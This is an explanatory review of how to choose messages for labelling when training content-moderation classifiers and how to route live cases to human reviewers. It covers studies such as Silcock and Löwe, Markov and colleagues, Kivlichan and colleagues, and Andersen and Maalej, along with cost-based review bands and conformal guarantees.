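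Cluster-Margin, which Citovsky and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021, suits very large batches because it clusters the pool only once, before the first round. In each round, it selects more low-margin messages than the batch can hold, then goes through their clusters from smallest to largest, taking one message from each and repeating until the batch is full. If the 1,000 messages with the lowest margins fall into 80 clusters and the batch size is 100, the first pass supplies 80 messages and later passes supply the other 20. If the 300 copies of the insult share a cluster, only one or two of them enter the batch.

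*Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm with provable guarantees for balancing diversity and usefulness when choosing a subset of training data. Any such guarantee depends on how usefulness is measured, and one model's uncertainty is a poor measure where that model makes confident errors.

### When the model misjudges its own uncertainty

Suppose every threat in the initial set mentions a weapon. The first model may learn to rely on mentions of weapons and give "I know which bus your son takes" a score of 0.02. Uncertainty sampling won't pick that message, so nobody labels it, and the next model makes the same mistake.

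Silcock and Löwe built two tasks to measure this, each with a target class that made up about 1% of the data. In the first, the classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups in Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments. All 50 hateful comments in the initial set targeted Muslims, although 240 of the 424 in the training data targeted other groups. In the second, the classifier had to find articles about world affairs or sport in AG News, a news collection. Its initial set had 50 articles about world affairs and none about sport. Each initial set also contained 50 random documents from outside the target class.

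The study compared random sampling with eight strategies, including discriminative active learning (DAL). DAL trains a second model to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then picks the documents that this model most confidently identifies as unlabelled. It retrains the second model after every five picks to avoid picking near-copies. DAL uses the classifier's embeddings but not its scores. The results are averages over 25 runs. "Omitted" is the part of the target class that was missing from the initial set.

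| Strategy | News: F1 | News: recall, omitted | Hate: F1 | Hate: recall, omitted | Hate: recall, anti-Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% | 23% |
| Core-set | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% | 22% |
| DAL | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% | 53% |

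The gap in the initial set hardly mattered for the news articles, because sports articles are easy to recognise once the model has seen a few. Least-confidence sampling produced the best classifier on the news articles but the worst on hate speech, where recall was 2% on comments about groups other than Muslims.

The biased start, which Silcock and Löwe blame for this, can't be the whole explanation. Least confidence also found only 10% of the anti-Muslim comments, the kind it started with. When they repeated the experiment with an initial set that included hate speech against all the religious groups, its F1 was still only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for random sampling. Uncertainty sampling seems to have failed because the classifier was poor throughout, so its scores were a bad guide to which comments to label next.

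A batch that contains many violations isn't necessarily good training data. Over ten rounds, least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, while a random sample of the same size would contain about a dozen. Yet random sampling led to much higher recall. The other 931 comments that least confidence selected were probably harmless ones that looked hateful to the model. Adding so many of them may have taught the model to give low scores to all comments that look hateful, including those that are hateful, as can happen when a developer mines only false alarms.

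DAL selected 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about the omitted groups. Its final classifier found just over half of the hateful comments about those groups and just over half of the others. But precision was below 0.2 for every strategy on this task, so more than four in five flags were wrong. DAL also did worse than the other active strategies on news, because most documents that differ from the labelled set aren't in the target class. A variant that takes half of each batch from documents the classifier assigns to the target class raised F1 to 0.67 on news and 0.18 on hate speech, but cut recall on the omitted groups to 37%. Like DAL, core-set selection doesn't use scores, and Silcock and Löwe can't explain why it did so much worse than DAL on hate speech.

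This is strong evidence that uncertainty sampling can do worse than choosing at random, but it comes from one dataset and one small model, DistilRoBERTa. The test set had only 63 comments about the omitted groups. The team also chose the number of training passes by testing random sampling alone, which may have favoured random sampling slightly. A larger guard model might recognise hatred of one religion after seeing hatred of another, but this needs testing, because Silcock and Löwe thought pre-training might prevent the problem in DistilRoBERTa and it didn't.

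### Finding violations that are too rare to surface

The loop can't start without examples of the violation. If one message in 1,000 violates a rule, labelling 1,000 random messages finds one on average and has a 37% chance of finding none.

Attenberg and Provost argued in 2010 that under these conditions people should search for examples instead of labelling the ones a model selects. They called this approach guided learning and studied it for classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. In their experiments, simple forms of guided search clearly beat active learning when the objectionable class was extremely rare.

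Whether search is worthwhile depends on how long it takes compared with labelling. Suppose a label takes ten seconds, and a person with a search box needs five minutes to find a violation. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, random labelling takes about 2 hours 47 minutes to find each one, so search is 33 times as fast. At one in ten, labelling takes 100 seconds per violation, and search is three times as slow. The two methods are equally fast at one in 30. An active learner that already finds violations efficiently lowers this break-even rate, so it makes sense to search at first and switch to active learning later.

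People find only what they think of looking for, however. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous a search term, and "birth control" seems precise, but articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic views. Likewise, a moderator who searches for drug slang will find the words that moderators already know. In later work, Attenberg and Provost observed that active learning can then overlook whole parts of a rare class, and warned that overall performance figures don't show this.

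OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, about filtering the training images for a picture generator, describes searching by similarity as well as by classifier score. The team first lowered the threshold until the classifier caught nearly all violent or sexual images, along with many harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. This reduced false alarms and exposed the labellers to relatively little harmful material, but it couldn't find the images the classifier still missed. To find those, the team added nearest-neighbour search, which looks for unlabelled images similar to known examples. The same method could work for messages like the one about the school photo. Once a moderator has found one, a developer can look up messages with similar embeddings, whatever their scores.

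A developer can also generate the first examples. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, prompts that specified the narrator, the time of the event and a word that had to appear. The sample prompt they print also forbids the phrase "self harm", presumably so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to look for it. When a category still had few examples after several rounds of active learning, they showed GPT-3 real ones and sent its imitations to labellers.

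More recent work also generates borderline cases. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes a contrast near the edge of a policy, and an image generator produces a picture of it. Several raters then vote on whether the picture breaks the rules. When they disagree, the system puts more effort into evaluating such cases. Disagreement may mean that the case needs an expert or that the policy needs clearer wording. The classifier can look up the selected pictures as reference examples when it makes a new decision. Generated images can cover situations that haven't yet appeared in traffic, but only those that the agent proposes.

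### OpenAI's moderation experiment

Markov and colleagues (2022) give one of the most detailed public accounts of active learning on a company's real traffic. They compared their own query strategy with random sampling in two runs, each starting with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 samples of production traffic, and chose about 2,000 of them to label and add to the training set. They evaluated every model on a separate set of about 5,500 production samples.

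The two strategies selected very different messages:

| Category | Random | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| No violation | 96.57% | 59.54% | 0.6 |

About 40% of the messages that active learning selected were violations, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. If these rates hold for all of the roughly 6,000 messages that each strategy chose, random sampling found about two hateful threats and active learning about 40. AUPRC also rose more with active learning in every category, by up to a factor of ten for rare ones. AUPRC is the better evidence that the strategy worked, because the number of violations was not very informative in Silcock and Löwe's experiment.

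It isn't clear which part of the strategy produced the result. The strategy combined a random sample, a random selection of messages that scored above a threshold, and the messages with scores closest to 0.5. Only the last is uncertainty sampling. The team adjusted the mixture over time and didn't report the proportions or test the parts separately.

The 40% figure doesn't settle the matter either. If the model is well calibrated, about half of the messages scored near 0.5 are violations, and more than half of the high-scoring ones are. If each method supplied a third of the batch, the two non-random methods would need a combined violation rate of 59% to produce the overall 40%, and many pairs of rates would give that. Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty sampling beat highest-score sampling on headlines, but their classifier was much simpler and they didn't test a mixture.

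The experiment by Markov and colleagues shows that a mixed strategy can greatly outperform random labelling when violations are rare. They didn't try diversity sampling because of the computation it requires, so larger gains may be possible. Another comparison suggests that labelling production traffic is worthwhile in itself. When they added 60,000 labelled production samples to their public and synthetic data, AUPRC on production traffic rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hateful content and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm.

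### Google's unsafe advertisements

Google Research (2025) used a much smaller set of labels in a study on classifying unsafe advertisements, which it published on its blog in August 2025. joejoe1313 (2025) summarises the study in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model given few or no examples first labels a large collection of ads. A clustering step then finds regions where ads with opposite machine labels overlap, and experts label pairs of ads from these regions that are close together but have different machine labels. The team fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process until agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, stops improving.

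Suppose the model labels "Lose 10 kg in ten weeks" as safe and "Lose 10 kg in ten days" as unsafe. If the experts give both ads the same label, the model is wrong about one of them. If the experts' labels differ, the pair shows where the boundary lies. The method uses the model's labels instead of its scores, so it can find errors the model makes with high confidence, as long as the model labels a similar ad differently. If the model labels every ad of some type as safe, there are no pairs with opposite labels, and the method misses the errors.

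According to joejoe1313, 250 to 450 expert labels collected over five or six rounds replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55–65% higher in relative terms, so a kappa of 0.30 would become about 0.48. The "10,000x" in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems, while the reduction in this experiment was between 220-fold and 400-fold.

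These results don't show how much the selection of pairs contributed, because the new labels came from experts and the old ones from a crowd. If success is measured by agreement with experts, training on experts' labels should help regardless of how the examples are chosen. In a fair test, the experts would label a few hundred ads chosen another way, with a similar share of unsafe ones.

Silcock and Löwe tested a related strategy, contrastive active learning, which selects documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. Starting from a biased set of labelled documents, it did well on news (F1 of 0.70) but found only 14% of the omitted hate speech, slightly less than random sampling. However, their small classifier started with 100 labels, while Google's language model could already label ads from a description. Boundary pairs are probably more useful when the model's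 first attempt is reasonably good.

### Does active selection beat random sampling?

Random sampling sometimes works as well as active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examined online direct preference optimization, in which a language model generates several answers and learns from which of them is preferred. Choosing prompts by entropy and then filtering the pairs of answers by the difference in their rewards offered little or no benefit over choosing at random. The paper suggests that the model's own answers already provide a rich choice of training pairs, and that pre-training leaves less for active selection to add.

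The result is weak evidence against active selection for safety classifiers. It covers only one strategy, two datasets and models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the task has no rare classes. Nearly every pair of answers is useful for training, whereas a random batch of messages may not contain a single threat. The argument about pre-training could well apply, however, to common violations that a language model already recognises.

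*LLM on a Budget* (2025) found the opposite for classification. It used a large language model to label texts for smaller classifiers, so better selection saved calls to the large model instead of human work. A strategy called M-RARU, which favours uncertain texts but keeps some randomness, beat random sampling for every type of classifier tested. On a German news dataset, a random forest reached 75% accuracy with 2,200 labels under M-RARU, but didn't reach it under random sampling even with all 6,150.

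The advantage varied with how well each classifier estimated its own uncertainty. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, benefited a lot. The paper describes the practical benefits as limited for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and calibrating transformers takes extra computation, which reduces the benefits further. That is discouraging for guard models, which are transformers, though the result may not apply to them because news topics are much more common than most violations.

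The earlier comparisons on transformers that Silcock and Löwe review found no consistently best strategy. Most used target classes that made up at least 5% to 10% of the data. Ein-Dor and colleagues (2020), for example, started with documents from a keyword search and found that active learning improved recall. They measured recall on the whole class, so the improvement could have come from finding more documents like those the search had already returned.

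The gain from letting the model choose inputs, rather than choosing them at random, seems to depend on how rare the class is and how good the model already is. When the class is common, random batches contain plenty of examples, so there is less to gain. When it is rare, most random inputs fall outside the class, but a poor model can also choose unhelpful inputs. A developer can check whether the model's choices help by selecting part of the first few batches at random and comparing the resulting classifiers on a separate test set. This puts fewer labels at risk than committing the whole budget to a strategy that may do worse than random sampling.

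### Why the chosen labels can't measure error rates

A labelled set that active learning has built looks like a convenient test set, but error rates computed on it can be badly wrong. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores 100,000 messages, and the team labels 1,400 of them, concentrating on the higher scores:

| Score | Messages | Labelled at random | Violations found | Messages per label | Estimated violations |
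|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 450 | 45 | 20 | 900 |
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 450 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The classifier flagged 300 of the 346 violations in the labelled set, so its recall seems to be 87%. But each label in the bottom row represents 200 messages, while each label in the top row represents two. Weighting each label by the number of messages it represents gives an estimate of 1,700 violations, of which the classifier flags 600, for a recall of 35%. The classifier also flagged 200 of the 1,054 harmless messages in the labelled set, which suggests a false-positive rate of 19%, but the weighted estimate is 0.4%.

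Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. The single violation in the bottom row counts as 200. If the sample had contained no violations from that row, the estimated recall would be 40%, and with three it would be 29%. Labelling more low-scoring messages makes the estimate steadier but leaves fewer labels for messages that would improve the model more.

Each message's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection, so every message needs a known chance above zero. Taking the 100 most uncertain messages gives those a chance of one and all the others a chance of zero, and weighting cannot correct for messages that had no chance of selection. Silcock and Löwe point out that keyword searches have the same flaw. This flaw also rules out prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two statistical methods that combine a classifier's predictions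 with a labelled sample to correct for its errors.

Audits of labellers can have the same problem. For each category, Markov and colleagues audit ten examples that an annotator marked as violations and ten that the model scored above 0.5, then compute the annotator's F1 against the auditor's labels. This works much better than a random audit, which would contain almost all harmless text. But a violation that the annotator marked as safe and the model scored at 0.03 cannot enter the sample. The F1 can therefore be used to identify an annotator who needs more training, but it overstates how many violations the annotator catches.

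The random part of Markov and colleagues' mixture gives every message some chance of selection, so a developer can use it to estimate error rates for common violations. It would help less with rare ones, because even if all 2,000 messages in a round were chosen at random, they would contain an average of only 0.6 hateful threats.

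## Deciding which live cases go to a human reviewer

Labels improve the next version of a classifier, but the current version has to handle the messages that arrive today. The system can let a message through, block it or pass it to a reviewer. Researchers call the third choice a reject option, because the classifier declines to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970 and gives two reasons for using it. Some inputs lie where the classifier can't tell the classes apart (ambiguity rejection), and others are too unlike the training data for any prediction to be reliable (novelty rejection).

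A review band is meant to catch ambiguous messages, and it catches an unfamiliar one only if the score happens to fall inside the band. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate novelty filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier runs. Developers can add this filter to any existing classifier, but the filter doesn't use the classifier's output, so it can miss familiar-looking inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

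### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a missed violation costs 50, a wrongly blocked message costs 5 and a review costs 1, in whatever unit the developer prefers. Assume that the score p is calibrated and that the reviewer is always right, which real reviewers aren't. The expected costs are then:

- 50p for letting the message through, because it is a violation with probability p
- 5(1 − p) for blocking it
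- 1 for sending it to a reviewer

Review is cheaper than letting the message through if p is above 0.02, and cheaper than blocking it if p is below 0.80. The review band therefore runs from 0.02 to 0.80. With M for the cost of a miss, B for a wrong block and R for a review, the general rule is to review when

R/M < p < 1 − R/B

Without reviewers, this system would block everything that scores above 5/55, or about 0.09. The review band extends only a little below that threshold and a long way above it, so it is far from centred on 0.5. The message about the school photo, which scored 0.03, falls inside the band because letting it through has an expected cost of 1.5. Finding the harmful messages at that score is tedious, since about 32 of every 33 are harmless.

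A review replaces whichever automatic decision has the lower expected cost, so it saves the smaller of 50p and 5(1 − p), before subtracting the cost of the review. This saving is greatest at the threshold, where it is about 4.5, so no message would be worth reviewing if a review cost more than that.

Ranking cases by expected loss also solves the earlier problem that distance from the 0.25 threshold depended on the scale. If a miss has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, letting through a message that scores 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.15, while blocking one that scores 0.50 has an expected loss of 0.50, so the second message should go to a reviewer first.

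The rule goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Its simplest version treats all errors as equally bad, so the band of probabilities sent to review is symmetrical around 0.5. If a review is a fifth as bad as an error, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If a review is at least half as bad as an error, the classifier decides every case itself.

Under Chow's rule, the decision depends only on which side of each end of the band a message's probability falls. If the band ends at 0.80, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but accuracy matters only near the two ends. Accuracy near the lower end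 is hard to check because violations there are rare. If 2% of the messages scored 0.02 are violations, a labelled sample of 500 contains about ten, give or take three.

Overconfidence can move the ends of the review band a long way. If a classifier needs a temperature of 2, a band from 0.02 to 0.80 in corrected scores runs from 0.0004 to 0.94 in uncorrected scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

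Chow also related the number of errors to the number of reviews. Suppose 1,000 messages include 100 on which the classifier has a 40% chance of being wrong, 200 with a 10% chance and 700 with a 1% chance. It should make 40 + 20 + 7 = 67 errors. Reviewing the 100 most doubtful messages removes 40 errors, reviewing the next 200 removes 20, and reviewing the remaining 700 removes only seven. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also notes these diminishing returns in Chow's result. If the scores are calibrated, a developer can plot expected errors against reviews without any labels, by adding up each message's chance of error.

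### A fixed band or a fixed number of reviews

The cost rule doesn't limit the number of reviews. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive in a day, with scores grouped around five values:

| Score | Messages | Expected cost of the best automatic decision, per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 600 | 2.50 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 0.75 |

The band from 0.02 to 0.80 contains 4,600 messages. Reviewing them all saves 5,900 after paying for the reviews. If the reviewers can handle only 1,600, they should take the messages that score 0.10 or 0.50, which saves 4,400, about three quarters of the benefit for about a third of the reviews.

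The order of review matters more when reviewers are short of time. If the same reviewers took the 1,600 messages with scores closest to 0.5, they would review all those at 0.50, then all those at 0.85, but only 600 of those at 0.10. The saving would fall from 4,400 to 2,900.

Limiting the number of reviews has the same effect as raising the cost of each one. If a review cost 2 instead of 1, the band would run from 0.04 to 0.60 and contain exactly these 1,600 messages. The message about the school photo would then fall outside it.

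A fixed band applies the same standard every day but lets the workload vary. If a coordinated attack doubles the number of messages at 0.10 and 0.50, the band sends reviewers 6,200 messages instead of 4,600, and a backlog builds up. Sending only as many of the top-ranked messages as reviewers can handle keeps the workload steady, but a message that would have gone to a reviewer on Monday may get an automatic decision on Tuesday. A real-time system also can't rank a day's messages until the day is over, so it has to estimate the right band from recent traffic and keep adjusting it.

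Neither approach does much to find violations among the lowest-scoring messages. At a violation rate of 0.005, the 95,000 messages in the bottom group include about 475 violations, more than any other group. Reviewing one of these messages costs 1 and saves 0.25 on average, so no review band based on these costs would include them.

### Two thresholds and a review budget

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study a system that accepts everything scoring above an upper threshold, rejects everything below a lower one and sends the rest to people. They look for the best pair of thresholds under a fixed budget. They assume calibrated scores and reviewers who make no mistakes, and leave errors of unequal seriousness for later work.

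The best band of scores to review depends on the measure of success. For accuracy, the expected gain from a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so reviewers should get the messages with p closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. For F1, the best threshold is half the maximum F1, so a classifier whose best F1 is 0.60 should have a threshold of 0.30. The most useful reviews are then not centred on 0.5, and the band can extend further on one side of the threshold than on the other.

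One study simulated 10,000 inputs with three distributions of scores, trying 900 pairs of thresholds and repeating each simulation 100 times. In the balanced distribution, half the scores clustered around 0.12 and half around 0.88, so the classifier alone would have an F1 of about 0.88. Reviewing 20% of the inputs raised this to about 0.93 at best. Precision rose quickly with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while recall rose more gradually. In all three distributions, each additional increase in review brought a smaller improvement.

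In their simulations, Muric and Minton tested only upper thresholds of 0.50 or more, so they couldn't find a review band that lies entirely below 0.50. This limitation hardly matters when F1 is 0.93, because the best threshold is then about 0.47, but it could matter a lot for a moderation classifier that detects rare violations with an F1 of 0.60.

They also applied the method to their company's system for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. It appeared to reach an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs reviewed. But they had no correct labels for these pairs, so they calculated F1 by assuming every score was a true probability. A real match with a score of 0.001 would therefore count as only a thousandth of an error. The result shows that most scores were close to 0 or 1, which keeps the review queue short, but it doesn't show that those scores were right.

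### Uncertainty or toxicity first

Kivlichan and colleagues tested ways of ordering comments for review, using real, labelled comments. They trained their models on comments written on Wikipedia discussion pages between 2004 and 2015, and tested them on other comments from the same source. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic. To imitate deployment, they also tested the models on comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites. The news comments covered different topics and contained more new words and disguised spellings, and only 2.5% of them were toxic.

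All the models were based on BERT, a pre-trained language model. The team compared five ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ordinary single model
- Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs per comment
- a deep ensemble of ten models
- SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which modifies a single network to behave roughly like a Gaussian process and so give better estimates of its uncertainty
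- an ensemble of SNGP models

Each model gave every comment a toxicity score p. A simulated moderator reviewed a fixed share of the comments, from 0.1% to 20%, and the model classified the rest. The team chose the comments for review either by toxicity, with the highest p first, or by uncertainty, with the highest p(1 − p) first, which is the same as putting the scores closest to 0.5 first.

For Monte Carlo dropout and the ensembles, p was the average over the runs or members, so the ranking didn't use the amount of disagreement among them. The study therefore tests whether these methods' average scores are better for ranking comments, but not whether reviewers should start with the comments on which the runs or members disagree.

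Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model alone would have classified wrongly. A perfect moderator changes the outcome only for those comments, so

system accuracy = model accuracy + capacity × review efficiency

Suppose a model classifies 92% of comments correctly, a moderator can review 5% of all comments, and the model was wrong about 40% of those reviewed. If the moderator corrects all of these errors, the system's accuracy is 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94. If the comments were chosen at random, the model would be wrong about only 8% of those reviewed, and accuracy would be 0.924. With a perfect ranking, every reviewed comment would be a model error, and accuracy would be 0.97.

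Kivlichan and colleagues report that ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity increased review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the combined system's AUROC by about 0.01 and its AUPRC by about 0.05. The AUROC gain is larger than it looks, because the models alone already had an AUROC of 0.97 on Wikipedia comments. On those comments, changing the review order improved AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review capacity tested. Without review, the AUROCs of all five methods were within about 0.001 of each other, so training ten networks improved AUROC very little.

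Ranking comments by the model's uncertainty catches more of its errors than ranking by toxicity score when moderators can review few comments, but this advantage disappears as capacity grows. A moderator who starts with the highest toxicity scores first sees comments that the model classified correctly, then reaches its false alarms. These models produced more false alarms than misses, so this order becomes more efficient as capacity grows. Ranking by uncertainty finds most of the errors it catches early, then becomes less efficient. On Wikipedia comments, its advantage lasted until the moderator was reviewing about 15% of comments. On news comments, where the toxicity ranking runs out of truly toxic comments much sooner, the advantage ended at about 2%.

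A crossover in efficiency is also a crossover in accuracy, because the identity links the two. Ranking by uncertainty still gave a higher AUROC at high capacities. This may be because toxic comments are rare, so each missed one affects AUROC much more than a false alarm does. A moderator who removes false alarms from the top of the list corrects many errors but finds few of the missed comments. So the claim that uncertainty works better at every capacity holds for AUROC but not for accuracy.

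Accuracy is a poor guide here. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia comments to 96.3% on news comments, even though its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78. A model that flagged nothing would have been about 97.5% accurate on the news comments.

The team also trained every model with focal loss. On Wikipedia comments, this raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 92.3% to 94.8%. To gain as much from human review, a moderator would have to check 5% of the comments with an efficiency of 49%. Models trained with focal loss tended to have the best AUROC after review. On news comments, the two review orders converged at a capacity of about 2% with this loss instead of crossing.

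Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that focal loss made the models slightly worse at recognising their own errors. They measured this with AUPRC, treating errors as the positive class and uncertainty as the score. For the ordinary model, focal loss lowered AUPRC from 0.405 to 0.380 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.358 to 0.302 on news comments. But AUPRC also falls when there are fewer errors, and focal loss reduced the number of errors by about a third on Wikipedia comments and nearly half on news comments. AUROC, which doesn't fall just because there are fewer errors, rose slightly in both cases. Focal loss may therefore not have made uncertainty any worse at ranking errors above correct predictions.

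Focal loss distorted the ordinary model's scores, raising its expected calibration error from 0.02 to 0.15 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.01 to 0.20 on news comments. This matters little for a queue ordered by closeness to 0.5, but a band calculated from costs would end up in the wrong place. SNGP models trained with focal loss avoided this problem on Wikipedia comments, with a calibration error below 0.01.

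The study compares only two review orders, and the cost rule gives a third. For three comments that score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.09, ranking by toxicity puts the 0.95 comment first, and ranking by uncertainty puts the 0.50 comment first. If a miss costs 50 and a wrong block costs 5, the cost rule puts the 0.09 comment first, because its expected cost is 4.5, compared with 2.5 for the 0.50 comment and 0.25 for the 0.95 comment. The experiment also used a simulated moderator that supplied the correct label, and Kivlichan and colleagues list tests with real moderators as future work.

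### Where the gain from review levels off

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, asked when a human moderator should stop reviewing a classifier's decisions. They plotted the combined accuracy of classifier and moderator against the share of texts reviewed, starting with the texts the classifier was least certain about. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, whereas reviewing texts at random would give a straight line between the same end points. They stop reviewing at what they call the saturation point, where the curve is furthest above the line.

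At that point the curve has the same slope as the line, so the next text in the queue is no more likely to be misclassified than a random text from the whole dataset. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, that chance is 6%, or about one correction for every 17 further reviews.

They tested this on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, film reviews and newsgroup posts, with three types of neural network. The measure was micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. The results for the Wikipedia comments with Monte Carlo dropout were:

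| Classifier | F1 without review | Share reviewed | F1 with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (a simple network) | 90.6% | 31.6% | 98.10% |
| KimCNN (a network with pre-trained word representations) | 91.4% | 29.1% | 98.39% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) | 94.1% | 23.9% | 99.37% |

The best classifier needed the least review and still produced the best result. By the identity above, DistilBERT would have misclassified about 22% of the texts it sent for review. Random review would have had to cover 89% of the texts to reach the same accuracy.

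The method of estimating uncertainty again made little difference. Monte Carlo dropout and five-model ensembles usually did slightly better than the ordinary network's probabilities, but the ordinary network reached similar F1 scores with similar amounts of review. Andersen and Maalej found that least confidence, the simplest formula they tried, gave the highest F1 in most cases.

Reviewing 24% of texts is still a lot of work. A platform with ten million messages a day would have to review 2.4 million of them daily.

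The saturation point doesn't depend on the cost of a review or an error. If every error costs the same, a review is worth doing as long as the chance of an error is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For DistilBERT, this threshold matches the saturation point only if an error costs about 17 times as much as a review. If an error costs 100 times as much, far more cases are worth reviewing. Oddly, a worse classifier also reaches its saturation point at a higher chance of error. For the simple network, which has an error rate of 9.4%, reviewing stops when the next review has a 9.4% chance of finding an error, although such a review is worth just as much as it would be for DistilBERT.

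Like Kivlichan and colleagues, Andersen and Maalej assume a moderator who makes no mistakes. They also calculated the stopping point from test data, so it could be wrong if live traffic differs. They acknowledge that high-confidence errors never reach the moderator, which is why the last fraction of a percent would take so much work to remove.

### Guaranteeing a maximum error rate

The cost rule minimises the expected cost but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, which selective classification can do. In selective classification, the classifier answers only when it is confident enough, and the developer looks at the share of inputs it answers and the error rate on those answers. Andersen and Maalej mention a version by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) in which the developer chooses the acceptable error rate.

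Such guarantees depend on a labelled random sample. Suppose a developer fixes a review band, then labels 300 random messages that the classifier decided by itself and finds no errors. If the true error rate on such messages were 1% or more, 300 correct decisions would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A developer who tries several bands on the same sample and keeps the best one would need a stricter calculation.

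When violations are rare, a low overall error rate isn't worth much. If one automatic decision in 200 concerns a violation, the classifier could miss every one of them and still have an error rate of 0.5%. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can limit the share of violations missed instead. A simple version has three steps:

1. Collect 199 violations that are a random sample of those in live traffic, and score them.
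2. Sort the scores, and use the tenth lowest as the lower end of the review band.
3. Let a message through without review only if it scores below that.

A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible positions in the sorted list. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%. This limit holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because only their order matters.

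However, the guarantee applies only if new violations resemble the sample, so a new slang word or a change in policy can invalidate it. It is also an average over all violations, so a classifier could satisfy it while missing every message like the one about the school photo, if such messages make up less than 5% of violations. A fair sample is also hard to collect, because violations that moderators found through the classifier's own flags will have unusually high scores.

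The method also doesn't limit the reviewers' workload. If the tenth-lowest score among the violations is 0.001, the review band may include half of all traffic. A developer who can't review that many cases has to accept a higher rate of misses or build a better classifier.

### A deployed system in a mine

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-month trial with real reviewers, although the system was built for workplace safety, not content moderation. A model that takes images and text as input checked footage from ten cameras in an underground mine for violations of 35 safety rules, such as failing to wear a helmet. For each short video segment, it output a probability for every rule and for "no violation".

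A person confirmed every prediction before the system recorded it, and the model's uncertainty determined the kind of review. When the entropy of the probabilities was low, the reviewer saw only the model's top answer and confirmed or rejected it. When the entropy was high, an expert chose among the three most likely answers. This reduces the attention reviewers need but not the number of reviews, and it suits a place where violations are few and somebody has to be accountable for each decision.

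The team set the entropy threshold at 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.99% if all the remaining probability is on one other class. They chose it by searching on validation data, a sensible method when a model's probabilities are this extreme.

The team reports that, in a test on 862 events, the top-answer path resolved 602 correctly and the three-answer path recovered another 247, leaving 13 errors. However, the model's top answer was correct for 602 events in total, so either all of those answers had an entropy below 0.001 or the count ignores which path each event took. The correct answer was nearly always among the top three, but these figures don't show how well entropy separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

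During the trial, people confirmed 96 violations. The system found 89 of them and the mine's ordinary inspection found 32, with 25 found by both. Some of the difference arose because the system ran all day and the inspectors covered only 18 hours. The comparison also leaves out violations that neither found. If the system and the inspectors had missed violations independently, there would have been about 18 of these. The real number could well be higher, since poor light or a distant camera makes a violation harder for both to see.

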